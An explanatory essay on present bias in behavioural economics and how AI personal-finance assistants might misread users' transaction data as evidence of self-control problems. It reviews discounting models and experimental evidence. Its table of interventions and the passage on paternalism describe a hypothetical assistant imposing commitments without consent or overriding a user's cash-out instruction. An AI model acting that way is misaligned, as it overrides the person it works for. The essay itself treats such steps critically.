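# When AI assistants mistake measurement artifacts for present bias

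## Present bias and what an assistant can do about it

Present bias is a tendency to overweight immediate costs and rewards, beyond any ordinary discounting of the future, so that people abandon their earlier plans. For example, someone decides on Sunday to go running on Monday, then stays in bed. The idea goes back at least to the ancient Greeks, but it took hold in economics only after David Laibson's 1994 doctoral dissertation, as O'Donoghue and Rabin recount in *Present Bias* (2015). Economists have since applied it to credit-card borrowing, retirement saving, job search and smoking. It now matters to the makers of AI assistants because assistants have begun to read people's financial records, and a series of hasty-looking choices in those records may or may not come from a self-control problem.

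Suppose a courier's employer lets her choose every Friday between $95 at once and $100 a week later. On eight of the last ten Fridays she took the $95, which cost her $40 in all. She has linked her bank account to an AI assistant and asked it to help her save. The assistant has to decide whether the early payouts show a lack of self-control and then what, if anything, to do about them.

The courier is invented, but assistants similar to hers already exist. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May 2026, that lets the chatbot read a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts. Anthropic followed in November with a similar feature for Claude, which reads up to 24 months of transactions, according to Mint's *Anthropic brings bank account connectivity to Claude* (2026). Neither system can move money. Both can detect that a payment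 arrived on a Friday, but they can't tell from the payment alone why the courier wanted it that day. She might have had rent due or doubted that the later sum would come.

### The model

Economists usually describe impatience with exponential discounting. A person looking ahead from today adds up the utility of each period, meaning the satisfaction or discomfort she feels in it, and multiplies by a factor δ (between 0 and 1) for every period of delay:

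U = u(0) + δ u(1) + δ² u(2) + δ³ u(3) + …

When each extra day of delay reduces an option's value by the same proportion, a person choosing between two dated options will make the same choice if asked again later. Economists call this time consistency.

People often don't behave that way. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, ask the reader to imagine choosing between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, virtually everyone would pick the seven hours, but they suggest that on the morning of April 1 most of us would put the task off and accept the extra hour. They appeal to introspection rather than data, but the example shows the pattern that the exponential model rules out.

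The quasi-hyperbolic model, which Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968, captures the pattern with one more parameter:

U = u(0) + β Σ δ^t u(t), with the sum running over t = 1, 2, 3, …

Here β discounts everything that is not immediate by the same proportion, however far off it is. When β = 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting, and any β below 1 means present bias. In a choice between next Tuesday and next Wednesday, β multiplies the value of both options and cancels out, so the person plans patiently. When Tuesday arrives, β multiplies only the value of Wednesday's option, which makes waiting less attractive.

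Suppose a user has β = 0.7 and δ = 1, and exercising tomorrow brings 8 units of discomfort that day and 10 units of well-being the day after. Today both are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, and she resolves to exercise. When tomorrow comes, the discomfort is immediate and only the well-being is discounted, so exercising is worth −8 + 0.7 × 10 = −1. Staying at home is worth 0, so she stays, even though she has learned nothing new and neither the discomfort nor the well-being has changed.

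The break-even point in this example is β = 0.8, and published estimates of β fall on both sides of it. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) uses 0.7 as typical of the estimates in the literature, but *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) reports two experiments on unpleasant work that gave 0.82 and 0.927. At either of those higher values, the user would get up and exercise without the assistant's help.

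A low δ doesn't explain short-term impatience as well as β does, because its effect compounds over time. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) consider a man who cares 1 percent more about his utility today than tomorrow. If he discounted exponentially, his yearly discount factor would be 0.99 to the power 365, or 0.026, and he would care roughly forty times as much about now as about a year from now, which nobody does. They conclude that any noticeable impatience over short delays points to present bias.

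This argument makes the courier look present-biased. If she turns down an extra 5 percent for waiting a week, and does so because of steady exponential discounting, then she values a dollar a year away at about seven cents. An assistant that did this calculation would reject that as absurd, set δ near 1, and infer a β of 0.95 or less. That figure is an apparent β, the value that a set of choices implies when the analyst assumes nothing else influenced them. But the model discounts utility, and O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that it does not apply to the dates on which money changes hands. The courier may spend Friday's $95 a month from now, or may already have spent it, so her true β could be 1.

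### Who asks for help

Two people with the same β can behave very differently, depending on whether they foresee their own present bias. A sophisticated person knows that her future selves will be as present-biased as she is now, while a naive person believes that she will carry out her current plans. In the exercise example, the naive user goes to bed expecting to weigh −8 against a full 10 in the morning, so she expects to go. The sophisticated user foresees the −1 and knows that she will stay at home.

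Only the sophisticated user has a reason to commit herself in advance. Suppose she could arrange tonight to be penalized more than 1 unit immediately if she skips exercise tomorrow. She would then exercise, avoid the penalty, and gain the 1.4 units that the plan is worth to her tonight. The naive user would see no need for the penalty because she already expects to exercise. O'Donoghue and Rabin made the general point in 1999 that a naive person never worries that tomorrow's self might choose an option that today's self dislikes.

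Most people seem to be partially naive, meaning that they expect some present bias but underestimate it. If the user's true β is 0.7 and she believes it will be 0.85, she predicts that exercise will be worth −8 + 8.5 = 0.5 in the morning, expects to go, and declines help just as a fully naive person would. So moderate self-knowledge can be useless in practice. Laibson's 2018 lecture cites evidence of at least partial naivety from gyms, retirement saving, smoking cessation and credit cards. It also describes an experiment by Fedyk whose participants had an estimated β of 0.82. They put other people's β at 0.87, which was close, and their own at 1.03.

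An assistant can't infer from a user's silence that she has no problem, because naive people don't ask for help and sophisticated people often have good reason not to. Laibson considered a fully sophisticated person with β = 0.7 who has a one-hour chore to do. The value of her time averages $20 an hour but varies a good deal from day to day, and each day of delay costs her $5. In his calculation, she prefers to leave the date open and procrastinate even when a binding deadline is free, because the deadline might fall on a day when her time is especially valuable.

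### From information to override

The table lists ways an assistant that suspects present bias can respond in the courier's case, from mildest to strongest. Several require power over the payout, which the products described above lack.

| Step | What the assistant does | What the courier can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Shows her that eight early payouts cost $40 | Everything she could do before, at no extra cost |
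| Reminder | Messages her on Friday morning about her savings goal | Ignore the message or switch it off, and cash out as usual |
| Default | Sets the payout to the later $100 unless she changes it | Change the setting and take the $95 |
| Added friction | Makes her wait 24 hours before an early payout | Take the $95, but not the same day |
| Commitment offered | Proposes a pledge that costs her $20 for any early payout this month | Refuse; once she accepts, cash out only at the price she agreed to |
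| Commitment imposed | Applies the same penalty, or a lock, without her agreement | Pay the penalty, or under a lock wait; complain or leave the service |
| Override | Receives her instruction to cash out and takes the later payment instead | Nothing through the assistant; she has to go round it to her employer |

Reminders and defaults are nudges. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines a nudge, roughly, as an intervention that changes what people do without changing the choices objectively open to them. Friction doesn't always fit that definition. A 24-hour wait keeps the $95 available to a courier who wants new headphones, but removes that option for one whose electricity bill is due at midnight.

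In theory, even plain information can backfire. Self-knowledge helps in the exercise example, where the effort is immediate. But cashing out brings an immediate reward, and O'Donoghue and Rabin found in 1999 that sophistication can make matters worse in such cases. Suppose the courier's payout grew every week she left it alone. A naive courier waits, because she trusts herself to hold out for the larger sum. A sophisticated one expects to give in near the end, sees less point in waiting, and gives in sooner. An assistant that convinced the naive courier of her own weakness might therefore lead her to cash out sooner. The result comes from a stylised model in which the person acts exactly once, so it supports little beyond caution about lecturing users.

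Unlike the milder steps, commitment restricts or penalises the user's own later choices. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) distinguish hard commitments, which carry real economic penalties or rewards, from soft ones, whose consequences are mainly psychological. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed instalment is a hard commitment, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is a soft one. They also found that they could not define a commitment device by its terms alone, because the same arrangement may serve self-control for one person and only convenience for another. Long gym memberships and small packets of junk food are both ambiguous in this way, and an assistant reading card statements would encounter this ambiguity constantly.

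It is hard to decide how strict a commitment tool should be. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of tools that help people limit their social media use, describes such tools as enforcing the present self's wishes on a future self it doesn't trust. If the tool is too easy to override, the commitment may fail just when the user needs it. But making the tool stricter also restricts a user who has a good reason to change her mind.

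An imposed commitment or an override shifts the decision from the user to the assistant. The user at least learns of an imposed commitment in advance, while an override contradicts an instruction the user has just given. Both fit the definition of paternalism in Laibson's lecture, a policy that advances a person's interests by restricting their freedom. His examples, which include laptop bans in class and deadlines set earlier than necessary, are familiar and fairly benign, and some arguments for paternalistic AI build on cases like these.

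Current products stay near the top of the table, though they recommend measures from further down. In a sample answer that OpenAI published with its finance feature, a user wants to save a little more, and ChatGPT proposes a $300 monthly cap on shopping, a 24-hour wait before any purchase over $75, and an automatic transfer of $500 a month to savings. Another sample answer, for a user with no linked accounts, suggests a 48-hour rule and removing saved cards from shopping apps. These are a default and several kinds of friction, but the user has asked for help and must set up each one herself. Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* (2026) likewise reports that Claude has read-only access. These limits may not last, since OpenAI says it wants to go from answers to action, and Mint notes that the industry is working on agents that make purchases and payments with the user's consent.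 Once an assistant can hold back a payment, its designers can choose whether to build in the measures in the last rows of the table.

### False alarms and misses

The reason to intervene is an internality, economists' term for a cost that a person imposes on her future self through a mistake such as present bias. Gottlieb and Zhang summarise a large literature in which regulation that accounts for internalities can raise welfare in markets where customers underestimate their own present bias. Measuring an internality requires deciding whether to use the preferences a person has when she plans or those she has on the day. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, which amounts to setting β = 1, but grant that economists have not agreed on a criterion. On that view, the user who skips her exercise loses 10 − 8 = 2 units.

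An assistant can go wrong in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it mistakes an unbiased user's sensible choice for present bias. For example, the courier might take her $95 to pay the electricity bill and avoid a $30 late fee. If the assistant locks the payout until the following week, she gets $100 but owes the fee, which leaves her $25 worse off than if it had done nothing.

A miss is a failure to recognise that a user is present-biased. Suppose instead that the courier decides every Monday to wait for the $100, gives in every Friday, and regrets it by Sunday. Her Friday deposits look the same as the first courier's. If an assistant reads them as a simple preference for early money and speeds up her payouts, it helps her lose $5 a week, or $260 over a year.

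Asking the user about her plans would separate these two, but a broken plan doesn't prove present bias either. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who, before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Partway through, she may want to walk. Her two choices conflict, and an observer can't tell from them alone which was better informed. She may have signed the contract without remembering how much running hurts, which she knows exactly once she is running. In the exercise example, if a sore knee raised the cost from 8 to 11, skipping would be right even at β = 1. An assistant that held the user to her plan would then be mistaking a real change of mind for present bias.

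Economists make both errors too. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned in 2015 that their colleagues sometimes attribute behaviour to present bias when it has other causes, such as habit or a misprediction of future tastes. They also objected to explaining away real present bias with contrived assumptions about transaction costs or cash shortages. Researchers can spend years debating a case and collecting better data, while an assistant may have only a few months of transactions and a user waiting for an answer. No published study appears to have measured how often assistants misdiagnose present bias in real users, or how much harm the mistakes do, so the evidence on both errors comes from economic experiments, theory and related work on AI systems.

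## How money choices and one-time data imitate present bias

The courier's Friday choices can reveal her true β only if she spends each payment on the day it arrives. If she can save or borrow, she can spend the money earlier or later, and her choices may depend on interest rates instead.

### Money received is not consumption

If the courier has room on a credit card that charges 25 percent a year, she can put $95 of spending on it today, wait a week for the $100, and pay off the card. After about 46 cents of interest, she is about $4.50 better off than if she had cashed out. Waiting is the better choice at any β, because even a courier who badly wants to spend today can do so and still collect the larger sum. If she instead owes a payday lender $95 and pays $10 for every week the loan runs, cashing out to clear the debt saves her $10, while waiting would gain her only $5. She should then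 take the $95, whatever her β.

*Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general argument. A person who can borrow and save freely at some interest rate should compare it with the rate that waiting earns, which for the courier is 5.3 percent a week. If waiting earns more, the later payment lets her afford everything the earlier one would, with money left over. If it earns less, she should take the money now. Her choice then reveals the interest rate she faces and nothing about her patience. A courier who cashes out because her debts charge more than waiting earns needs cheaper cash, and a lock on her payouts would only keep her in debt.

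People don't always make this comparison. *How soon is now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2020) asked 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi to split sums of money between an earlier and a later date. Most of those with substantial savings sometimes took part of the money early, even when waiting four weeks paid far more than the going rate of interest. They seem to have treated the payments partly as money to spend when it arrived. So an assistant can't dismiss choices over money as uninformative. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger did, however, find much less present bias in them than in choices about unpleasant work.

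### How an unbiased user gets a β of 0.79

Some couriers can't borrow and spend each payment as it arrives. Their choices over money do reflect how they value the present, but present bias is only one reason to want a dollar today. Suppose one such courier is short of cash this month, so a dollar is worth m times as much to her now as it will be later, and she believes any delayed payment will arrive with probability q.

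The assistant asks her two questions on the same day. What sum today would be as good as $100 in one month? And what sum in six months would be as good as $100 in seven? Call her answers N (near) and F (far). She is indifferent when

m × N = β δ q × 100, so N/100 = β δ q / m

β δ⁶ q × F = β δ⁷ q × 100, so F/100 = δ

In the far question, β and q multiply both payments and cancel, and her shortage of cash is over by then. An assistant that assumes nothing else is going on will take the far answer as δ and the near answer as β × δ. Dividing one by the other gives

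apparent β = β × q / m

The courier has no present bias (β = 1), but with q = 0.95 and m = 1.2, her apparent β is 0.79. That is just below the break-even point of 0.8 in the exercise example, so the assistant would expect her to stay in bed.

Her choices would also look like a textbook case of present bias. If δ = 1, she takes $90 today over $100 in a month, because 1.2 × 90 = 108 is more than 0.95 × 100 = 95. But she would rather have $100 in seven months than $90 in six, since she doubts both payments equally and expects to have enough cash by then. For the weekly payout, she takes the $95 whenever q/m is below 0.95, so either a doubt of slightly more than 5 percent or an m of about 1.06 is enough on its own.

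The formula holds only if the shortage is temporary. If dollars will be just as scarce next month, m multiplies both near payments and cancels, and the apparent β rises to 0.95. If the courier has enough cash today but expects to be short in six months, when her insurance is due, m instead raises the value of the sooner of the two far payments. The apparent β is then 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14, and she seems to overweight the future even though she is unbiased.

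This result also depends on her doubting all delayed payments equally. If she thought that every extra month added another 5 percent risk, she would see the payment in seven months as riskier than the one in six. Her far answer would fall to δq, the assistant would mistake her doubt for ordinary impatience, and the apparent β would be 1/1.2 = 0.83. The calculation also treats utility as proportional to money. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that this assumption exaggerates present bias when people are averse to risk.

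An assistant that sees only the 0.79 can't tell whether q or m produced it. The two call for different help, and neither calls for a commitment to wait. If the courier is short of cash, an advance or a later due date on a bill might help. If she doubts that the $100 will come, she needs a credible promise, such as a written payment date from her employer, backed by evidence that earlier deferred payouts arrived in full.

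### Averaging over different users

A company with many users might estimate a single β from all of them and use it as a starting guess for each new one. This can produce present bias where none exists. Suppose half the users have a monthly discount factor of 1, meaning that they don't discount the future at all, and the other half have a factor of 0.5. Everyone discounts exponentially, so nobody is present-biased. The average discount factor is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 at one month and (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625 at two. An analyst who fits the quasi-hyperbolic model to these averages solves

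β δ = 0.75 and β δ² = 0.625

and finds δ = 0.83 and β = 0.90.

The average falls more slowly in the second month because the impatient users have already discounted most of the future's value, so the average increasingly depends on the patient users. An analyst with data for only two delays can't detect the error, which appears in the third month, when the fitted model predicts an average of 0.52 but the true average is 0.56. Fitting each user separately would give β = 1 for everyone, so none of them needs help with present bias, and the assistant should not apply the average to them.

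A single person's uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the courier thinks her employer is equally likely to be sound or in trouble. If it is sound, every deferred payout will arrive. If it is in trouble, it has an even chance of collapsing each month and taking her payout with it. Her chance of being paid is 0.75 after one month and 0.625 after two, so at δ = 1 she also gets an apparent β of 0.90. But she won't abandon her plans. Today she would accept $83.33 in one month in place of $100 in two. If the firm is still paying next month, she will be more confident that it is sound, and will again accept $83.33 at once in place of $100 a month later. A credible promise from the employer would help her.

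### The one-day test as a diagnosis

The doubtful courier fails a test of stationarity because her answers change when both payments move further into the future. She passes a test of time consistency because she makes the same choice about the same dated payments when the assistant asks again. Her choices would also be time-invariant if she answered the question "now or in a month" the same way whatever the date. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) shows that any two of these properties imply the third, so stationarity and time consistency are equivalent only if a person's choices are time-invariant. The courier's choices aren't, because she learns about her employer as the months pass.

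An assistant that asks all its questions on one day can test only stationarity, whereas a self-control problem is a failure of time consistency. Halevy measured both in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 immediately and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and Halevy recorded the smallest amount for which the student would wait. On the same day, the students made the same choices between payments four and five weeks away. They chose again four weeks later, when the earlier of those payments had become immediate. The experiment took place in weekly tutorials that the students had to attend anyway, so collecting a later payment took no extra trip.

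Halevy reports in the abstract that at least half the students were time-consistent, that three-quarters of these were also stationary, and that about half of the inconsistent students were stationary too. Based on those rounded shares, an assistant that treated every failure of stationarity as a self-control problem would flag about 37 out of 100 students. A third of those flagged would be time-consistent, and the assistant would miss half of the 50 who are inconsistent. The table compares these figures with the paper's own counts. The lenient count ignores differences of one dollar, since a student who is indifferent between two options could choose either.

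| Basis | Flagged by a one-day test | Flagged but time-consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded shares, per 100 people | about 37 | about 12 | 50 | 25 |
| Main experiment, 117 students, strict count | 51 | 15 | 61 | 25 |
| Main experiment, 117 students, lenient count | 37 | 14 | 47 | 24 |
| Second experiment, 59 students, strict count | 25 | 3 | 34 | 12 |

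In the main experiment, between 29 and 38 percent of the people the test flagged were time-consistent, and the test missed between 41 and 51 percent of the inconsistent people. It did better in the second experiment, where the figures were 12 and 35 percent, but the sample was half the size.

These rates still overstate how well the test diagnoses present bias, because inconsistency ran in both directions. On the strict count, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students became less patient when the day came and 24 became more patient, a split that Halevy could not statistically distinguish from an even one. Of the 51 students flagged, only 22 showed the pattern that present bias predicts, while the other 29 were more patient about the near payments than the far ones. A careful assistant would flag only the 22. Halevy's counts imply that at most 14 of them later became less patient, so the assistant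 would identify at most 14 of the 37 students who did, and at least 8 of its 22 flags would be wrong.

Doubt and shortage of cash explain part of this. Halevy suggests that some of the students who were time-consistent but not stationary distrusted the experimenter at first and would trust him more if the money was still on offer after four weeks. Another 25 students always took the immediate $100 on at least one of the two dates it was offered, and they included 18 of the 37 who reversed towards the present. A temporary shortage of cash fits their choices better than extreme present bias, which should make someone take every immediate payment on both dates. Only 4 of the 25 gave the same answers both times.

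*Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting*, by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, looked directly for such shortages among 240 adults from farming households in rural Nigeria, whose finances the researchers were already following through weekly interviews. Each participant divided ten vouchers between tomorrow and a month from now, and also between two and three months from now. Two months later the researchers returned unexpectedly and let participants divide the second set again. Of the participants, 37 percent satisfied all three properties, 19 percent violated only stationarity, 20 percent violated only time consistency, and 24 percent violated both. A test run only on the first day would therefore have flagged 43 percent of participants, but 44 percent of those flagged were time-consistent. It would also have missed 45 percent of the participants who were time-inconsistent. Only 10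 percent of all participants violated both stationarity and time consistency in the direction of the present.

Janssens and colleagues also explained how changes in wealth can produce these results without present bias (β = 1). Someone who can't borrow or save, and who is poorer now than she expects to be in two months, takes more of the near money early. She fails the one-day test but keeps to her plan. If she instead loses wealth unexpectedly during those two months, her first-day answers match, but she takes more money early than she had planned when the date arrives. The researchers therefore compared participants who had little access to informal credit and had lost more than 80 percent of their wealth with everyone else. In the first group, 47 percent gave matching answers on the first day but later shifted towards the earlier payment, against 18 percent of the rest.

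Nobody assigned the losses at random, so the comparison can't prove that they caused the reversals, and poor self-control can also drain savings. But a steady self-control problem should have affected the first-day choices too, and these participants had passed the one-day test. They needed cash or credit, and an assistant that responded to their broken plans by locking up their savings would have made the shortage worse.

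### When controls hide real present bias

The earliest payment in Nigeria came the day after the choice. Researchers often add a short delay like this so that both payments seem equally reliable and are equally easy to collect. In the notation above, the delay makes the same q apply to both payments. But if tomorrow already counts as the future, β cancels too, and a choice between tomorrow and next month can't show whether someone is present-biased.

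Balakrishnan and colleagues tested how short the delay can be before this happens. They paid everyone through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile-money system, and held every session in the morning. One group received any money due that day by the time they left the session. The other group received it by six in the evening, at least four hours later. People in the immediate group put 47.7 percent of their budget on the earlier date when that date was today and 44.9 percent when it was two or four weeks away. The researchers estimated β at between 0.90 and 0.92. In the evening group, the shares were 43.6 and 42.9 percent and the estimated discount on future payments was below 1 percent, so a few hours' wait removed almost all the measured present bias.

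Doubt about the payments and shortage of cash don't easily explain this result. Afterwards, 98 percent of participants said they had expected both payments to arrive on time, and the estimates for individuals were not significantly related to measures of how short of cash they were. The researchers also avoided dates when many people would need money, such as when school fees were due. The immediate group happened to include fewer people who were short of cash, which should have made the group look less present-biased. The effect is small, but it suggests that some present bias over money is real.

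The Nigerian and Kenyan results are compatible. In Nigeria, Janssens and colleagues compared choices made two months apart, before the harvest, when average household wealth fell by about 17 percent, so households had time to run short of cash. Balakrishnan and colleagues, working in Kenya, asked all their questions in a single session and varied only how soon the money came.

This makes a β close to 1 hard to trust as well. If the courier's payouts take until the next day to clear, her Friday choices might give that estimate even if she is present-biased about anything she can have at once. An assistant that concluded she had no self-control problem would then miss one in her everyday spending, where the reward comes immediately. She might need help with self-control that neither cash nor a promise from her employer would provide.

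### Plans that change without temptation

Asking a user twice is better than asking her once, but she may have a good reason to change her plan, as with the sore knee. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, designed an experiment in which present bias alone shouldn't change anyone's plan. Students in Bologna had to listen to 20 minutes of unpleasant noise and ranked three dates for it: that day, two weeks later or four weeks later. They received €30 at the end of the experiment whichever date they got. Someone who discounts the future, with or without present bias, should want to postpone the noise as long as possible, both on the first day and when asked again two weeks later.

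Only 7 percent of the students ranked the dates that way, and about two-thirds wanted to get the noise over with at once. Among the 90 who had not listened in the first session, 20 reversed their earlier ranking of the remaining two dates when they came back. In total, 51 percent were inconsistent in some way, counting differences between near and far choices too. Casari and Dragone think uncertainty about how burdensome the task would be on a given day played a large part. As evidence, they report that 38 percent of the 114 students offered the right to revise their ranking were willing to pay for it.

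The experiment doesn't rule out temptation as completely as its title suggests. Of the 20 students who reversed, 13 had planned to listen in the second session and then preferred to put it off. A present-biased student who also disliked waiting for the noise might do that. The other 7 moved the noise forward, which present bias can't explain. Casari and Dragone concede that their account is harder to disprove than a pure discounting model because it is compatible with so many patterns. Still, when a user changes her plan because the day has turned out differently, an assistant only needs to leave her free to change it, and some people evidently value that freedom enough to pay for it.

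Giné and colleagues studied how people change their plans when much larger sums are involved. They asked husbands and wives in rural Malawi to divide 20 tokens, together worth roughly a month's wages, between a payment 61 days away and one 91 days away. Shortly before the first payment, they returned unannounced to 661 people, set out each person's original division in two dishes, and invited them to divide the tokens again between two empty dishes beside it. With their earlier choice in view, 65 percent changed it. Of those, 52 percent moved money to the sooner date and 48 percent to the later one.

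Some of these changes look like self-control problems. People whose earlier answers had suggested present bias moved more money forward, and so did people the researchers visited within six days of the payment. The timing of the visits was random, which makes the second result good evidence, but the average effect was only about 125 kwacha on a stake of 2,000. The link with earlier answers held only for people who showed no sign of expecting money to be worth more to them at some times than at others. The researchers found little sign that pressure from a spouse explained the changes. Their estimates for family emergencies and mistakes were too imprecise to rule out large effects.

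Careless answers can also make a false diagnosis appear to come true. Suppose a user divides the 20 tokens at random each time, and happens to put 12 on the sooner date in the near question and 5 in the far one. She looks present-biased. When the assistant repeats the far question, another random answer will probably put more than 5 tokens on the sooner date, as though she had given in to temptation. She needs no help with self-control, though a clearer question might be useful. When Giné and colleagues measured a person's present bias, they avoided this problem by leaving out the choice that the person could later revise. An assistant that checks its diagnosis against a user's later behaviour would have to do the same.

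## Evidence of present bias in effort and consumption

People can't save or borrow hours of unpleasant work, such as dull typing, so when they choose when to do it, they also choose when to suffer it. This makes their choices about such work a better guide to β than their choices about money. Experiments on unpleasant work provide some of the strongest evidence that present bias exists, and an assistant that always attributed it to measurement artifacts would fail some of its users.

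### Work planned in advance and revised on the day

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) followed students at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks. The students had two tedious jobs, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in Tetris. Each task was one row of Greek or four lines of Tetris and took a little under a minute. In the first week, each student used sliders to divide tasks between the second and third weeks. In the second week, they divided the same work again without seeing their earlier answers. They did this at five exchange rates, which set how many tasks on one date replaced a task on the other.

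Several features of the design addressed other explanations. Students had to complete at least 10 tasks of each job every week, so they couldn't avoid the trouble of logging in. They did these tasks before making any choices, so they knew what the work was like. A random draw then picked one of their choices, and they had to do the work that choice specified. Students who finished everything received $100 in the seventh week however they had divided the work, so the date of payment couldn't affect their choices.

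While both dates were still ahead, the 80 students in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier one. When that date arrived, they cut the number to 24.1, about 9 percent less. To convert this into a β, the researchers used the students' responses to the exchange rates to estimate how steeply the discomfort of work rises with each extra task. With that estimate, they could infer β from the size of the cut, because β cancels out of the advance choice but not the choice made on the day. Their estimate of β was 0.888 for the two jobs together, 0.900 for Greek and 0.877 for Tetris.

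Suppose a student with this β has 50 tasks to divide one for one between two weeks. With the estimated discomfort curve and δ = 1, she plans to do 25 each week. When the first week arrives, she does 21 or 22 and leaves the rest for the second.

The average student in the experiment postponed about two minutes of work, so any help from an assistant would have to be nearly effortless to be worthwhile. The effect also shrank when the students repeated the procedure in weeks four to six. Judging by the averages for the two rounds, they cut only about 0.7 tasks the second time. Augenblick and colleagues point out, however, that people willing to work for weeks for a single payment at the end may be more patient than most.

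Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the cuts. The students revised their plans with an average of eight hours left before the midnight deadline, and only 8 of the 80 ever had less than two hours. They might also have been unsure in advance how burdensome the work would be, but in the researchers' simulations such uncertainty generally raised the estimate of β, which would hide present bias.

### The same students choosing over money

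In the first and fourth weeks, the students also divided $20 between an earlier and a later date. They received any money due that day in cash before leaving the laboratory, which avoided the short delays that can hide present bias. Even so, the 75 students who completed this part of the study put only about 50 cents more on the earlier date when that date was today. The estimated β was 0.974 for all their choices and 0.988 for only those with a three-week delay. Both estimates were significantly higher than the one for effort, and the second was not significantly different from 1.

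The students also put everything on a single date in 86 percent of their choices over money, but in only 31 percent of their choices over work. Sprenger (2015), in *Judging Experimental Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, notes that people who can borrow and save elsewhere should allocate money this way. But so would someone who can't borrow and values each extra dollar equally, so the pattern is only suggestive.

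### Who wanted to be held to a plan

In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues offered the students a form of commitment. The students could choose whether their advance plan or their revision on the day would have a 90 percent chance of determining the work they had to do. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured the plan, but only 9 percent wanted commitment when it cost them 25 cents.

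If every student had tossed a coin, about 40 would have chosen commitment, so the figure of 47 is weak evidence by itself. The difference between the students who chose commitment and those who didn't is better evidence. In the first round, before commitment was offered, the students who later chose it cut their work by 3.6 tasks on the day, and their estimated β was 0.835. The others cut theirs by 0.9 tasks, and their estimated β was 0.965. A student who revised her plan because the work was harder than she expected would have had reason to stay free to revise it again. The students who chose commitment seem instead to have recognised a tendency in themselves that they wanted to restrain.

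The link between measured present bias and demand for commitment is too weak to diagnose any one person. A student whose β was 0.1 lower was only about 6 percentage points more likely to commit, and Sprenger estimates that measured inconsistency explains about 5 percent of the variation in demand for commitment. When the researchers classified each first-round β as either present-biased or not, the label didn't predict who would commit. An assistant that treated a request for a deadline as proof of present bias would often be wrong.

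### The average across studies

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. All came from experiments in which people divided money or work between two dates, as the Berkeley students did. The table shows the paper's averages, which exclude three estimates that had an outsized influence on the results.

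| Reward | Estimates (studies) | Average β, weighted by precision | Average β, allowing for differences between studies | β after each of three corrections for selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 193 (20) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Effort | 24 (9) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.99, 0.90, 0.93 |

Estimates of β from studies of money also varied with when researchers made the "immediate" payment. The estimated β was about 0.04 lower when they paid by the end of the session than when they paid later the same day. This fits the results of Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment in Kenya.

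The corrections in the last column address selective reporting. Researchers who expect present bias may be readier to publish a β of 0.8 than a β of 1.2. Imprecise estimates should miss the true value by more than precise ones, but equally often in each direction. If the high ones go unreported, the imprecise estimates that remain will be too low on average. Imai and colleagues found signs of this pattern, and it was stronger for effort. The line they fitted to the effort estimates was

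reported β = 0.993 − 2.06 × standard error

An estimate with a standard error of 0.04 should therefore be about 0.91. A perfectly precise estimate would be 0.993, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

The gap between money and effort also depends on the correction. It was 0.089 uncorrected. It fell to 0.015, which was not significant, when the researchers assumed that the distortion grows in proportion to the standard error, and to 0.068, which was still significant, when they assumed that it grows with the square of the standard error. Imai and colleagues describe the selective reporting as modest and put the corrected β for effort at 0.90 to 0.93.

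That range seems reasonable, because low estimates can be imprecise even when nobody has withheld a result. Augenblick and colleagues reported results for both groups, and the students who chose commitment had a lower β and a larger standard error (0.055 versus 0.022). A straight-line correction would adjust for that pattern as if it came from selective reporting. But nine studies of effort are too few to settle which correction is right.

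Individuals vary far more than the averages do, so an assistant that assumed from this average that most users have a mild problem with effort would misjudge many of them. The Berkeley students' estimates for effort had a standard deviation of 0.20, though part of that is measurement error. About 56 percent of the students came out as present-biased, while 29 percent showed the opposite pattern and took on more work when the day came.

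### Separate estimates for effort and money

An assistant also needs to know whether users foresee their own present bias. Earlier experiments on this, including Fedyk's, assumed that a person has the same β for work and for pay. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. They recruited people online for three days of typing tasks at wages of 1 to 9 pence per job, and each job required more typing than the last. Participants chose how many jobs to do that day and on later days, and predicted some of their own future choices. The researchers paid everyone on the evening of the third day. Across these choices, both work and pay were sometimes immediate and sometimes delayed.

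Write β_e for effort and β_m for money. Over three days δ hardly matters, so a participant earning a wage w keeps adding jobs until the discomfort of one more reaches a limit that depends on the dates:

work today, pay later: β_m × w

work later, pay later: (β_m / β_e) × w

work today, pay today: w

Suppose she has no present bias over money (β_m = 1) and knows it. Her β_e is 0.75, but she believes it is 0.85. With pay still to come, she plans tomorrow's work up to a limit of w/0.75 = 1.33w, but when tomorrow arrives, she stops at w. The ratio of the second limit to the first is 0.75, her true β_e.

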